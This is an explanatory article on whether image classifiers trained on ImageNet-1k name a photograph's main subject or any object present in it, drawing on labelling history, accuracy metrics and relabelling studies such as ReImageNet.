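# Does an image classifier tell the subject of a photograph from objects that merely appear in it?

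## What a photograph's label says and what a classifier learns from it

An image classifier is a computer program that takes in a photograph and returns a class from a fixed list, such as "laptop", "fountain" or "tabby cat". Developers train it by feeding it many labeled photographs and adjusting its internal numbers until its answers match the labels as often as possible. The best-known collection of such photographs, ImageNet-1k, holds over a million images, each labeled with one of 1,000 classes, and has long been the standard test of image classifiers. Giving each photograph one label makes training and scoring easier, but many photographs show more than one thing.

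A photograph of a protest might show a crowd filling a street and holding up placards, with a marcher's dog near the bottom edge. The photograph contains a dog, but almost anyone would say it is of a protest. Its label in a dataset depends on how the people who built the dataset found the photograph and what they asked about it, and may well be "dog".

The intended subject of a photograph is what the photographer meant it to show. Viewers usually have to infer it, and datasets rarely record it. An incidental object, such as a dog that happens to be in the picture, is visible without being the intended subject. The dog's presence is a fact about the image, but its relevance depends on how much a person would think it worth mentioning. A dog with a slogan painted on its coat is more worth mentioning than one half hidden behind someone's legs. In training, a classifier receives only the pixels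 and the recorded label, with no direct information about whether the dog is present or how relevant it is.

### Scores, probabilities and loss

A single-label dataset records one class for each image, and the usual classifier for such data works as follows. For every class *k* on its list the network computes a score *z*ₖ, which can be any number. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

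*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

With only two classes, and scores of 3 for "placard" and 2 for "dog", the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27. Because they always add up to 1, anything that raises the probability of "dog" must lower that of "placard", even though a photograph can contain both.

The standard measure of error in training is cross-entropy loss, which for a single photograph equals −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the recorded label. The formula has no term for the photograph's other contents. The loss is 0.11 when *p* is 0.9, 0.69 when *p* is 0.5, and 2.30 when *p* is 0.1.

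Now imagine 100 photographs much like the protest picture. All of them show placards and a dog, 80 carry the label "placard" and 20 carry the label "dog", and nothing in the images gives away which got which. The model has to give the same output for all of them. If it assigns probability *q* to "dog", the total loss is

*L*(*q*) = −80 ln(1 − *q*) − 20 ln *q*

Setting the derivative to zero gives 80/(1 − *q*) = 20/*q*, so *q* = 0.2. At that value the total loss is 50.0, compared with 69.3 at *q* = 0.5 and 92.9 at *q* = 0.01. The best output for "dog" is therefore 0.2, although every photograph contains a dog. This is a good estimate of how often photographs like these carry the label "dog", but not of the chance that they contain one.

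The assumption that nothing in the photographs helps predict the label is important. Suppose that the dog stands in the foreground in 25 of the photographs, and that 15 of those 25 carry the label "dog", against 5 of the other 75. A model that uses this difference can output 0.6 for "dog" when the dog is in the foreground and about 0.07 when it is not, which reduces the total loss from 50.0 to 35.2. Such a model would name the dog when it is prominent and the placards otherwise, which resembles a sense of what the photograph is about. But the arithmetic would be the same if the cue were visible grass instead of a dog in the foreground. Using any cue that predicts the label can lower the cross-entropy, whether or not a person would accept that cue as a reason for the label.

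A multi-label dataset records every class that applies, and a classifier for such data usually has an independent yes/no output for each class. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + exp(−*z*)), converts each class's score *z* into an output *p* separately, so the outputs need not add up to 1. Each class also has its own loss, which is −ln *p* where the correct answer is yes and −ln(1 − *p*) where it is no. If the 100 photographs had complete yes/no labels, with "placard" and "dog" both marked yes every time, the loss would keep falling as both outputs approached 1. A score of 5 for each class would give two outputs of 0.993.

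Changing the outputs without changing the labels helps much less. If a developer keeps the single labels and treats every unrecorded class as a "no", the "dog" output is trained on 20 yeses and 80 noes, and its best value is 0.2 again. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, replaced softmax with independent outputs on ImageNet-1k and kept the single training labels. They scored each network's top answer against all the labels that human raters had accepted for the image. Accuracy rose in all their comparisons, by 0.4 to 1.1 percentage points depending on the size of the network and the length of training. A gain this small is about what one would expect if the missing labels are the larger part of the problem.

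### How ImageNet-1k got its labels

Deng et al. (2009), in *ImageNet*, introduced the parent collection, which then held 3.2 million images under 5,247 concepts, and described a way of gathering them with Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. ImageNet-1k followed in 2012, as the material for an annual recognition contest. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, retraced the procedure because they suspected that its design had shaped the labels:

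1. The creators chose classes from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns by meaning.
2. For each class they queried several image search engines, in several languages, with the synonyms of the class name. They also added the parent category to the query, so that the class "whippet" led to a search for "whippet dog" as well.
3. Every image that came back took the class behind the query as its proposed label.
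4. Mechanical Turk workers saw a description of that one class, with links to Wikipedia, and a grid of candidate images. They selected every image that contained an object of the class, under explicit instructions to ignore clutter and occlusions.
5. Several workers saw each grid, and an image entered the dataset only if a convincing majority had selected it. The size of that majority varied from class to class.

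The search query fixed each image's label, and the workers could only accept or refuse it, without knowing what the other classes were. This was practical because few people can keep 1,000 classes in mind. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues later had people classify images from the full list, as reported in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). The most common mistake among untrained annotators was to miss a relevant class because they did not know it existed.

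Suppose the dog at the protest is a whippet. (ImageNet-1k has no general class for dogs, but it has 118 breeds.) Someone's caption mentions the whippet, a search for "whippet dog" brings up the photograph, and a worker has to decide whether it contains a whippet. It does, and the march counts as clutter, so the photograph enters the dataset as "whippet". If the same photograph had turned up in a search for another object in the street, it would have been given that object's label, and the workers would have been just as right to approve it.

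*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) shows a wedding scene with a groom, a suit, a bow tie and a gown in the foreground. All four are ImageNet-1k classes, but the image is labeled "picket fence", after the fence in the background. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) includes a photograph from the "computer mouse" class that also shows objects from at least 11 other classes, including a keyboard, a monitor, a printer and a desk. It is hard to say which of these objects the label should name.

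The labels are still related to what photographs are of. Search engines find images partly through the text that people attach to them, and people tend to write about what they consider worth mentioning. Shankar and colleagues credit the good quality of ImageNet's dog labels to descriptions on the photo-sharing site Flickr, which the dog's owner often wrote. The search query therefore brings some information about a photograph's subject into the label, even though no worker judged what the subject was. A study by Tsipras and colleagues gives an idea of how much. They examined 2,156 multi-object images, which contain objects from two or more ImageNet-1k classes, and asked several annotators which object in each was the main one. They counted the object that most annotators chose as the main object, and it differed from the recorded label in 650 of the images, or 30%. That is a lot of mismatches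 for a standard test, but a label drawn at random from the objects in each image would have missed the main object at least half the time.

### Top-1, top-5 and any-label accuracy

The contest organisers set aside 50,000 images for validation and 100,000 for a test set whose labels they never published, so researchers normally report results on the validation images. The organisers gathered these up to three years after the training images, using a procedure meant to copy the original. Like the training labels, the validation labels therefore came from a query followed by a check that the object was present in the image.

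Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the model's highest-scoring class matches the recorded label. In the example of the 100 photographs, a model that outputs 0.8 for "placard" and 0.2 for "dog" has "placard" as its top class every time, so its top-1 accuracy is 80%. The other 20 photographs count as errors because their recorded label happened to be "dog", although each also contains a placard.

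The organisers saw this difficulty early and adopted top-5 accuracy, which counts an image as correct if the recorded label is among the model's five highest-scoring classes. On a photograph of a cluttered desk, a model can list the desk, the monitor, the keyboard, the mouse and the mug, and it no longer has to guess which of them the search query named. But the model also gets five guesses on photographs with only one object. Shankar and colleagues point out that ImageNet-1k has exactly five classes of turtle, some of them difficult to tell apart, so a model that recognises a turtle of some kind can list all five and be certain to include the right one.

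Any-label accuracy avoids both problems but requires more annotation. It is the share of images for which the model's highest-scoring class matches any valid label. Shankar and colleagues call it multi-label accuracy, and Beyer and colleagues call their version ReaL accuracy. Across the 72 models Shankar and colleagues tested, the median model scored 8.9 points higher on this measure than on top-1, which was too harsh, and 7.4 points lower than on top-5, which was too lenient.

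Any-label accuracy also can't show whether a classifier tells a photograph's subject from incidental objects, because it counts an answer as correct if the object is merely present. "Placard" and "dog" are both valid labels for all 100 protest photographs, so a classifier that always answered "dog" would score 100%, the same as one that always answered "placard".

### ReImageNet

Any-label accuracy is only as good as the list of valid labels it uses. The most thorough list to date is ReImageNet, which appeared in August 2026. The Visual Recognition Group at the Czech Technical University in Prague, which had been auditing ImageNet-1k for some years, made it by relabelling all 50,000 validation images from scratch. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) describes the process.

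The group trained seven annotators, aged 16 to 50, to do the labelling. None was a specialist in wildlife, which makes up much of ImageNet-1k. The group divided the 1,000 classes into 97 clusters of related ones so that nobody had to consider them all at once. Before labelling, an annotator looked through the images in each class and wrote a working definition, sometimes renaming the class if the old name did not fit the images. The annotator then drew a box around each object that belonged to any of the 1,000 classes and labelled it with every class that applied. Software suggested boxes and listed the 20 classes that a recognition model rated most likely, but the annotator could ignore these suggestions.

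The rule for ReImageNet was to label the objects that stand out on first viewing, roughly those a person notices within five seconds. The group had started with a stricter rule that called for labeling every visible object, but gave it up. Under the final rule, the whippet at the protest gets a box only if a viewer would notice it without having to hunt for it.

Annotators could also mark a box as containing a toy, drawing or other likeness, a reflection, an object recognisable only by reading text, or five or more instances of a class. The fifth mark, "dominant", matters most here and is for objects that a person notices immediately, whatever their size. A tiny hockey puck is dominant in one photograph, while a doormat that takes up most of the frame in another is not. An image can have several dominant objects. It can also have none, even when it contains only one object from the list.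 In the protest photograph, an annotator might well box both the placards and the whippet but mark only the placards as dominant.

The dominant mark comes closer to relevance than anything in the original labels, but it records what catches the eye, which may not be what the photographer meant to show. The mark is also sparse, and the group's test of dominant objects includes only 668 of the 16,666 multi-label images in ReImageNet. The group introduced new marks during annotation and is still applying them in a second round of checking, so a missing mark is weak evidence that the mark doesn't apply.

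About 12% of the original labels are wrong, 33.3% of the images are multi-label, and 3.8% contain no object from any ImageNet-1k class. These categories overlap. The wrong labels belong to 2,763 images with a single valid label that differs from the recorded one, 1,387 images with several valid labels that do not include the recorded one, and the 1,886 images with no valid label. The recorded label is valid for the other 15,279 multi-label images, which make up 92% of all multi-label images. The label on a crowded photograph therefore usually names something that is there but leaves out the rest, as "whippet" does for the protest.

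The figures may still change slightly. An earlier dataset card for *ReImageNet*, from May 2026, listed 32.7% of images as multi-label and 4.7% as having no valid class.

### Why estimates of the multi-label share differ

Earlier estimates of the share of multi-label images in this same set of photographs ranged from 11% to 30%. The 11% figure derives from *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021). In its own trial run, the Prague group found a share well above 30%, which Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) reported in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* a few months before ReImageNet.

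| Study | Validation images examined | Labels that people could accept | Multi-label share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northcutt and colleagues | 5,440 that an algorithm had flagged as likely errors | The recorded label and one alternative | 11.0% |
| Beyer and colleagues | 24,889 on which models did not all agree with the recorded label | Proposals from six models, plus the recorded label | Just under 30% of those examined; 14.9% of all 50,000 |
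| Shankar and colleagues | 20,000 | Top answers of 72 models | 18.2% |
| Tsipras and colleagues | 10,000, ten from each class | A shortlist, usually of fewer than five, from ten models' top-5 answers and the recorded label | 21.6% |
| Kisel and colleagues (2026) | 31,250, from 625 classes | Any of the 1,000 classes | 37.9% |
| Volkov and colleagues | All 50,000 | Any of the 1,000 classes, for objects that stand out | 33.3% |

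The percentages differ partly because they have different denominators. Northcutt and colleagues were looking for wrong labels, and their 11% is 597 of the 5,440 images that looked suspicious, not an estimate for the whole dataset. Beyer and colleagues sent an image to human raters only if at least one model disagreed with the recorded label, and otherwise kept that label. Their results give 14.9% if the denominator includes the images that no rater saw, and nearly 30% if it doesn't.

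The candidate labels matter at least as much. In all four of the earlier studies, people judged labels that models had predicted, so an object could not be counted if no model had predicted its label. If all 72 models in the study by Shankar and colleagues had predicted "whippet" for the protest photograph, it would have been recorded as a single-label image despite the placards in it. Northcutt and colleagues offered their workers two candidates, so an image with six valid labels could be recorded with at most two.

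The studies also differ on what counts as a second label. Beyer and colleagues accepted synonyms, and since ImageNet-1k has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", a photograph of one pair of sunglasses can count as multi-label. Tsipras and colleagues allowed one label per object but treated a car and its wheel as two objects. The ReImageNet annotators used one label for near-synonyms, but gave a woollen cardigan both "cardigan" and "wool". Excluding images in which a single box accounts for all the labels leaves 15,754 multi-label images, or 31.5% of the total. This is the better figure for how often an ImageNet-1k photograph contains a second object.

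The trial run's annotators were told to label every object from the 1,000 classes, which pushes up its share of 37.9%. They also skipped most of the wild animals, and a photograph of a snake or a bird probably contains fewer other objects than a photograph of a desk. Labels often differed between studies even for the same photographs. Kisel and colleagues compared the earlier relabelling efforts in 2024 and found that more than one study had reviewed about 57% of the validation images, but the images that every reviewing study labelled identically made up only 33% of the set.

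## The view that a classifier names any object it finds

On this view, a classifier recognises objects but doesn't distinguish the subject from the rest. Each class's score rises when something in the picture looks like that class, whether or not the photographer meant it as the subject. In a photograph of a protest, a whippet may raise its class's score slightly more than the placards raise theirs, so the classifier answers "whippet". In the next photograph of the same march, it may answer "placard". Both answers name something in the picture, but top-1 accuracy counts one of them as an error.

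The way ImageNet-1k was labelled makes this view plausible. The label "whippet" appears on portraits of whippets and also on street scenes that include one, and these images have the look of a whippet in common. If a street scene also contains placards, the pixels often don't show why the search query was for the dog and not the placards. One would expect a network trained on a million such photographs to become very good at recognising objects but much less good at predicting which of them the label refers to.

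If a classifier names any object it finds, it should lose top-1 accuracy on images with multiple objects and recover it when any object in the image counts as a correct answer. Tsipras and colleagues found almost exactly this in 2020.

### Scoring answers against everything in the image

They first had to establish what was in each of their 10,000 validation images, which they did in two stages. The first stage, called CONTAINS, repeated the question that ImageNet's own workers had answered. Several workers looked at each image with about 14 candidate labels and judged whether the image contained each one. The workers accepted too many labels. On nearly 40% of the images, they chose another label at least as often as the recorded one, and they sometimes approved as many as ten classes even when they saw only one object.

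The second stage, CLASSIFY, showed new workers the most popular candidates side by side. They picked one label for each distinct object and identified the main object. If one worker chose "Scotch terrier" and "soccer ball" and another chose "toy terrier" and "soccer ball", a program treated the two terriers as one dog, because nobody had listed them as separate objects. Without this step, uncertainty about a breed would have looked like a second animal. A majority vote then settled the number of objects in each image, which produced the set of 2,156 multi-object images.

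Top-1 accuracy was more than 10 points lower on multi-object images than on single-object images for every model tested, from weak ones to the best of the time. The gap almost disappeared when the label of any object in the image counted as correct.

Classifiers' mistakes also suggest that they name any object they find. Tsipras and colleagues sorted the 1,000 classes into 11 broad groups and found that a standard network, ResNet-50, mostly confused groups whose members appear together in photographs. When a network labels a photograph of a dog as a piece of furniture, it may well be naming the sofa under the dog.

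Beyer and colleagues reached a similar result in the same year with a separate set of labels, called ReaL (for "reassessed labels"), that covers most of the validation set. They used 256 images labelled by experts to narrow 19 models down to six, whose suggestions included 97.1% of the experts' labels at an average of 7.4 suggestions per image. Five raters answered yes, no or maybe to each suggestion on the images that needed checking, and a statistical model combined their answers, giving less weight to raters who seemed to make more mistakes. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. They left out the other 3,163 images, which ended up with no label.

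Any-label accuracy on such a set is

*A* = (1/*N*) Σᵢ [*p*ᵢ ∈ *L*ᵢ]

where *N* is the number of images, *p*ᵢ is the model's highest-scoring class for image *i*, and *L*ᵢ is the set of valid labels for that image. The bracket equals 1 if *p*ᵢ is in the set and 0 if it isn't. Top-1 accuracy is the same formula with *L*ᵢ cut down to the recorded label. Later versions also add equivalent classes to *L*ᵢ, so that "laptop" counts for "notebook computer". They differ on images with no valid label, where Kisel and colleagues counted any answer as correct and Volkov and colleagues, like Beyer's group, excluded the image.

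ResNet-50 scored 76.1% on the recorded labels and 82.9% on ReaL. NoisyStudent-L2, the best single model of 2020, scored 88.4% and 90.6%. The recorded labels, treated as a model's answers, scored only 90.0% on ReaL. But the models' gains on ReaL overstate the effect of crowded images, because the two scores cover different sets of images. If ResNet-50 had missed the recorded label on all 3,163 images that Beyer and colleagues left out, dropping them alone would have raised its score from 76.1% to 81.2%. The actual effect of dropping them is surely smaller, but not zero.

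### What the errors consist of

A more direct approach is to go through a model's errors and see what it named. Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, automated this for 962 models, using existing multi-label annotations. In one example, a photograph labelled "ox" also shows a barn and a fence. Answers like "barn" made up to 60% of a model's top-1 errors. Such errors were more common for artefacts than for animals and plants, where models more often confuse one species with another.

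Even any-label scoring counts some correct answers as mistakes. In *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues had a panel of experts review all 676 apparent mistakes that a large model, ViT-3B, made on images with multi-label annotations. In 298 cases (44%), the answer was correct, the image was too unclear to decide, or the labels were at fault. After the review, the model's any-label accuracy rose from 96.3% to 97.9%.

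That left 378 real mistakes. The panel judged about 41% of them to be major errors, obviously wrong to a person. It attributed about 14% to spurious correlation, meaning that the model named something that often accompanies what the image shows but was not there. A classifier that named only objects it found would not make mistakes of this kind, but they account for only about 50 of some 20,000 images. On ordinary ImageNet photographs the best models nearly always name something that is present, so this part of the view looks secure.

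### Accuracy by number of labels

ReImageNet allows a finer test, since many of its images have three, four or more labels. Volkov and colleagues broke down any-label accuracy by the number of labels per image for ten models of several kinds. A supervised classifier such as EVA-02 learns from images with class labels. A vision-language model (VLM) such as SigLIP 2 learns to match images with captions, and classifies an image by comparing it with the names of the classes. A multimodal large language model (MLLM) such as GPT-5.4 or Qwen3-VL accepts an image and answers in text, which the researchers matched to the nearest class name. DINOv3 learned from images without labels, and the researchers classified each photograph using the training images that DINOv3 represents most similarly.

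| Model | 1 label | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 (supervised) | 91.5% | 90.7% | 91.0% | 92.3% | 90.9% | 92.3% |
| SigLIP 2, largest version (VLM) | 89.7% | 87.7% | 87.6% | 88.2% | 87.0% | 87.6% |
| DINOv3 (nearest neighbours) | 89.0% | 86.3% | 84.8% | 84.1% | 82.5% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.4 (MLLM) | 77.9% | 76.7% | 76.9% | 78.6% | 78.5% | 79.0% |
| Qwen3-VL (MLLM) | 76.0% | 78.5% | 78.8% | 80.9% | 78.4% | 82.0% |
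| *Number of images* | 31,448 | 8,463 | 4,082 | 2,103 | 1,048 | 970 |

The figures stay roughly flat from two labels to six or more. The last two columns cover about a thousand images each, so differences of about two points there mean little. DINOv3 is the only one of the five whose figures decline much.

This mostly supports the view. A model shown a crowded desk is as likely to name something on it as a model shown a desk with only two objects, even though the extra objects could cause errors. But one might have expected accuracy to rise with the number of labels, because an image with six valid labels allows six correct answers. Volkov and colleagues suggest that extra labels do help, but that images with many labels tend to be complex scenes full of small objects, which are harder to recognise. The table can't separate the two effects. It would also look much the same if every model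 always named the largest object.

The advantage of having more targets is easier to see in weaker models. In the earlier relabelling of 625 classes by Kisel and colleagues, the language model PaliGemma 2 scored 40% on single-label images and 55% on multi-label ones, and InternVL3.5 went from 68% to 77%. EVA-02 gained only about a point. Single-label images may also be harder for other reasons (they probably include more close-ups of dogs, whose breeds are hard to tell apart), but a 15-point gain suggests how permissive any-label scoring can be. A model may score well on crowded images because it recognizes the objects well or because it has more chances to match a label.

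### The drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2

The boldest use of the view is to explain a drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2, a set of 10,000 new test images that Recht and colleagues collected in 2019, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models lost 11 to 14 points of top-1 accuracy on it, which raised doubts about how well they work on new photographs. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* that the drop mostly does not come from a weakness in the models. By their count, about 48% of the ImageNetV2 images have more than one valid label, against about 16% of the original validation images, so top-1 accuracy can count a valid answer as an error on many more images.

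Across 315 models tested on both sets, top-1 accuracy was between 6 and 14 points lower on ImageNetV2. The drop in any-label accuracy was smaller, between 0 and 11 points, and for 78 models it was less than one point.

They also devised a stricter measure, average subgroup multi-label accuracy (ASMA). For an image with *k* valid labels, it compares the model's *k* highest-scoring classes with those labels. It averages the results within each group of images that have the same number of labels, then averages the groups with equal weight. (The formula in the paper compares all 1,000 classes one by one, which would put almost any model above 98%. The reported scores are much lower and presumably come from a narrower count.) On this measure the drop was between 0 and 6 points. It was under one point for only four models, all from the VOLO family. During training, another network gives VOLO models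 a separate label for each patch of an image, so they learn about more than one object per photograph.

Anzaku and colleagues conclude that their results do not support the reported large drop. Their figures don't fully support this conclusion, because most of the 315 models still lose at least a point on any-label accuracy, and some lose as many as 11.

The comparison between 16% and 48% is also unreliable, because the two numbers come from different procedures. The 16% is based on the ReaL labels, while the 48% comes from an earlier project by the same group, described in *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (Anzaku, Hong and colleagues, 2024). In that project, annotators chose from 20 suggestions per image, all from one model, and more experienced annotators reviewed the difficult cases. More suggestions and a second review will produce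 more labels whatever the images contain. ReImageNet has since put the share for the original images at 33.3%. When Shankar and colleagues examined 1,000 images from each set by hand, they found 30.0% in the original and 34.4% in ImageNetV2.

ImageNetV2's longer lists of valid labels also affect the any-label result, because they make it easier to be right on the new images and so narrow the gap.

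A simple calculation shows how much the share of multi-label images could explain at most. If top-1 accuracy is 10 points lower on multi-object images, raising their share from 16% to 48% lowers overall accuracy by 0.32 × 10 = 3.2 points. Even if it is 15 points lower, the overall drop is less than 5 points. With Shankar's shares and the 10-point difference, the drop is 0.4 points. ASMA weights every group equally, so the share of multi-label images does not affect it, and any drop that remains must have another cause. Anzaku and colleagues acknowledge that a difference persists among images with the same number of labels.

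Engstrom and colleagues instead traced most of the drop to a statistical bias in how the replication, ImageNetV2, selected its images. After they corrected for it, only about 3.6 points remained to be explained. Shankar and colleagues had five trained people classify images from both sets, and used multi-label scoring for people and models alike. The people did equally well on the two sets, while every model did worse on ImageNetV2. On the 590 classes of objects, the human lead over the best model grew from 4 points to 10. If extra labels explained the whole drop, the gap between people and models should have stayed about the same.

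A smaller experiment in the same study by Anzaku and colleagues supports the view better. They cut objects out of ImageNet images and pasted two, three, four, six or nine of them at random onto a black background. These images have no subject and no setting that could help identify the objects. The best model, a version of EVA, scored 74.5 on ASMA, and for some images with nine objects, its nine highest-scoring classes matched the objects exactly. Scores were lower than on real photographs, which is unsurprising for such odd pictures. A model trained with one label per image can evidently respond to many objects at once, and it spreads its probability among them when none is the subject.

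### Whether the choice among objects is random

Any-label accuracy gives equal credit for every object present, so these results don't show which object a model prefers, or why. Testing for a preference requires comparing how often the model matches the recorded label with how often it would match by picking one of the objects at random.

A classifier that picked at random among two or more objects in an image would match the recorded label at most half the time. A model that labeled 80% of single-object images correctly would therefore fall to 40% or less on multi-object images, a loss of at least 40 percentage points. Tsipras and colleagues observed much smaller losses. They note that models matched the recorded label much more often than a random choice would, even on images where people considered another object the main one.

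Beyer and colleagues compared classifiers, class by class, with an imagined "unbiased oracle" that picks one of an image's valid labels at random. They looked at 253 classes for which the oracle would match the recorded label less than 90% of the time. "Desktop computer" is an extreme case, since 87% of its images also show a monitor and 78% a keyboard. The oracle would score 29.9% on this class, while NoisyStudent scored 71.1% and even VGG-16, a much older network, scored 60.0%. On "convertible", whose images often also count as "car wheel" or "grille", the oracle would score 73.0% and NoisyStudent scored 97.6%.

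The ReImageNet results allow a similar check on newer models. On the multi-label images, choosing at random among each image's labels would match the recorded label at most 39% of the time. EVA-02 matches the recorded label on 91.3% of the 48,114 images that have a valid label, or about 43,940 images. Given its accuracy on single-label images, at most about 29,580 of these matches can be single-label images. At least 14,360 or so must therefore be multi-label images, which means EVA-02 matches the recorded label on at least 86% of the multi-label images.

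Peychev and colleagues found a trend in the same direction. As models improve, they at first name a valid object other than the labelled one more often, because they recognise more objects, but this becomes less frequent among the best models. If models chose among objects arbitrarily, there would be no reason to expect this decline.

A defender of the view can reply that it doesn't require the classifier to choose at random. A classifier may name whichever object it recognises most easily, and the objects that bring up a photograph in a search may tend to be easy to recognise. This seems right, but it weakens the view considerably, from "any object" to "the object the model recognises most easily". Training on the recorded labels also cannot be the only reason classifiers favour the labelled object. The largest SigLIP 2 model learned from captions and not from ImageNet's labels, and by the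 same calculation it still matches the recorded label on at least 79% of the multi-label images.

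## The view that a classifier picks out the most prominent object

The object that a classifier recognises most easily is often the largest, most central and clearest one in the picture. Photographers give their subjects these same qualities. If subjects are usually prominent, a model that names the most prominent object will usually name the subject. On this view, a classifier can come close to identifying the subject, although nobody trained it on what photographers intend. It will label the photograph of the protest "placard" and not "whippet".

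### How photographs, captions and labels favour the subject

Someone photographing a whippet gets close to it, points the camera at it and waits until it is in focus. In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) measured the effect of such habits on ImageNet-1k, using the boxes that annotators had drawn around the labelled objects. On average the boxes take up about half the image, though the objects themselves fill rather less because each box includes some background. Most of the boxes are near the middle of the frame, and very few are in the corners. Among the classes, toyshops have the largest and most central boxes, balance beams the smallest, and volleyballs the least central.

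*Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) described "photographer's biases" in the position and scale of objects in ImageNet. *Mitigating the Bias of Centered Objects in Common Datasets* (2021) reported that most commonly used datasets have too many centred objects, and pointed out that a self-driving car may need to recognise objects at the edge of the image.

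Vision-language models such as CLIP learn from images and their captions, and captions also tend to focus on the subject. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) notes that most of these captions are short, and people writing a short caption tend to describe the main thing in the picture. Even long captions usually open with a one-sentence summary. The team tested how well a version of CLIP adapted to long captions matched detailed descriptions to photographs. Removing the opening sentence reduced its performance by 17.1%, even though all the later details remained. Swapping the first and fourth sentences reduced it by 9.7%.

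ImageNet's labels are less closely tied to the subject, because they come from search queries. Still, in the 2020 study by Tsipras and colleagues, the label named the main object in 70% of multi-object images. A photographer makes the subject prominent, someone describes it, and a search engine finds the photograph through the description. Each step is unreliable, but over a million photographs the steps together could easily make prominence a useful cue to the label. Training would then reward a model for using that cue, as in the earlier example of the dog in the foreground.

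Prominence also makes an object easier to recognise. Fatima and colleagues cut the labelled object out of each image, used software to fill the hole, and pasted the object back at a chosen size and position. ConvNeXt-Base, a strong supervised classifier, was right 79.8% of the time when the object sat in the centre and took up a quarter of the image, but only 59.6% of the time when it took up a sixteenth. Position mattered less. Moving the object to the top right corner lowered accuracy by 3 percentage points at the larger size and 9 at the smaller.

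Much of the effect of position seems to come from the training photographs. When the group retrained another classifier, ResNet-50, on equal numbers of images of each kind, the gap between centre and corner for the smallest objects shrank from 9 points to 1.5. The retraining used the same two positions as the test, so the result may not hold for other positions. An object 56 pixels wide is also hard to recognise, whatever a model has learned about where photographers place their subjects. And because each image has only one pasted object, the test can't show which object a model picks out when there are several.

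### Accuracy by object size

Volkov and colleagues report such a test in the supplementary results for ReImageNet. They ranked the labelled boxes in each of the 16,666 multi-label images by area, then checked whether a model's top answer matched the label of the largest box, the second largest, and so on. The last column of the table, the first column divided by the fourth, is the share of valid answers that named the largest object.

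| Model | Largest | Second largest | Fifth largest | Any valid label | Largest, as a share of valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 (supervised) | 58.8% | 32.7% | 10.0% | 91.1% | 64.5% |
| SigLIP 2, largest version (VLM) | 57.5% | 31.0% | 8.7% | 87.7% | 65.5% |
| DINOv3 (nearest neighbours) | 55.8% | 30.3% | 9.1% | 85.3% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 (MLLM) | 51.2% | 26.5% | 7.7% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
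| Qwen3-VL (MLLM) | 52.8% | 26.6% | 8.0% | 79.1% | 66.7% |
| Gemma 4 (MLLM) | 49.5% | 26.3% | 8.0% | 75.6% | 65.5% |
| *Number of images* | 16,666 | 15,754 | 3,840 | 16,666 | |

Volkov and colleagues tested ten models and found that all of them match the largest object in 50–59% of images, the second largest in about 26–33%, and the fifth in about 8–10%. They take this to confirm a strong saliency bias, a preference for whatever stands out.

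The drop from 59% to 10% makes the bias look stronger than it is, because the fifth column covers only images with at least five boxes. If the five boxes all had different labels, a model that was right 91% of the time and chose among them at random would match the fifth box in about 18% of cases. The actual figure of 10% is about half that.

A box may also have several labels, and two boxes may share a label, so a single answer can match more than one box. EVA-02's matches with the five largest boxes add up to about 18,000, although it gave only about 15,180 valid answers. The group's cumulative figures avoid this double counting. EVA-02 matches the largest box in 58.8% of images, at least one of the two largest in 84.7%, and at least one of the five largest in 90.7%. So about 65% of its valid answers name the largest object, 28% name the second largest but not the largest, and 7% name only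 a smaller object.

A model that picked at random from the valid labels would name the largest object at least 39% of the time, and somewhat more because some boxes have several labels. EVA-02's 65% is therefore a clear preference for the largest object, but it still names something else in about a third of its valid answers.

The last column shows that when the models give a valid answer, they choose the largest object about equally often, whether they learned from class labels, from captions or, like DINOv3, from images alone. Gemma 4 matches the largest object much less often than EVA-02 does, but only because it gives fewer valid answers. This suggests that the preference depends more on the photographs than on how a model was trained. Large objects may be easier to recognise, though on about 10% of images a typical model fails on a crop of the largest object but succeeds on a crop of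 a smaller one.

EVA-02's answer also matches the recorded label more often than it matches the largest object, in at least 14,360 of the images compared with about 9,800. In at least 4,560 images, therefore, it matches the recorded label even though the largest object has a different one. Its accuracy on images with wrong labels suggests that at most about 970 of these matches repeat a labeling mistake. The rest make up more than a fifth of all the multi-label images.

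A classifier that just named the biggest object in the picture could not do this. It would have to either tell a small subject from a large backdrop or have learned which class is usually the label when certain classes appear together. For example, it could have learned that a photograph with a desk and a computer mouse is more likely to be labeled "computer mouse" than "desk".

### Accuracy on dominant objects

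ReImageNet marks objects that a person notices immediately as "dominant", which allows a more direct test on the 668 multi-label images that have these marks. In the looser of the group's two tests, an answer is correct if it matches any dominant object. The stricter test uses only the 323 images whose dominant objects all have the same label, so each image has only one right answer.

| Model | Any dominant object (668 images) | The one dominant label (323 images) |
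|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 (supervised) | 76.7% | 74.3% |
| EfficientNetV2 (supervised) | 70.8% | 63.2% |
| SigLIP 2, largest version (VLM) | 78.6% | 75.9% |
| DINOv3 (nearest neighbours) | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| GPT-5.4 (MLLM) | 78.1% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-VL (MLLM) | 75.6% | 67.8% |
| Gemma 4 (MLLM) | 79.3% | 82.0% |

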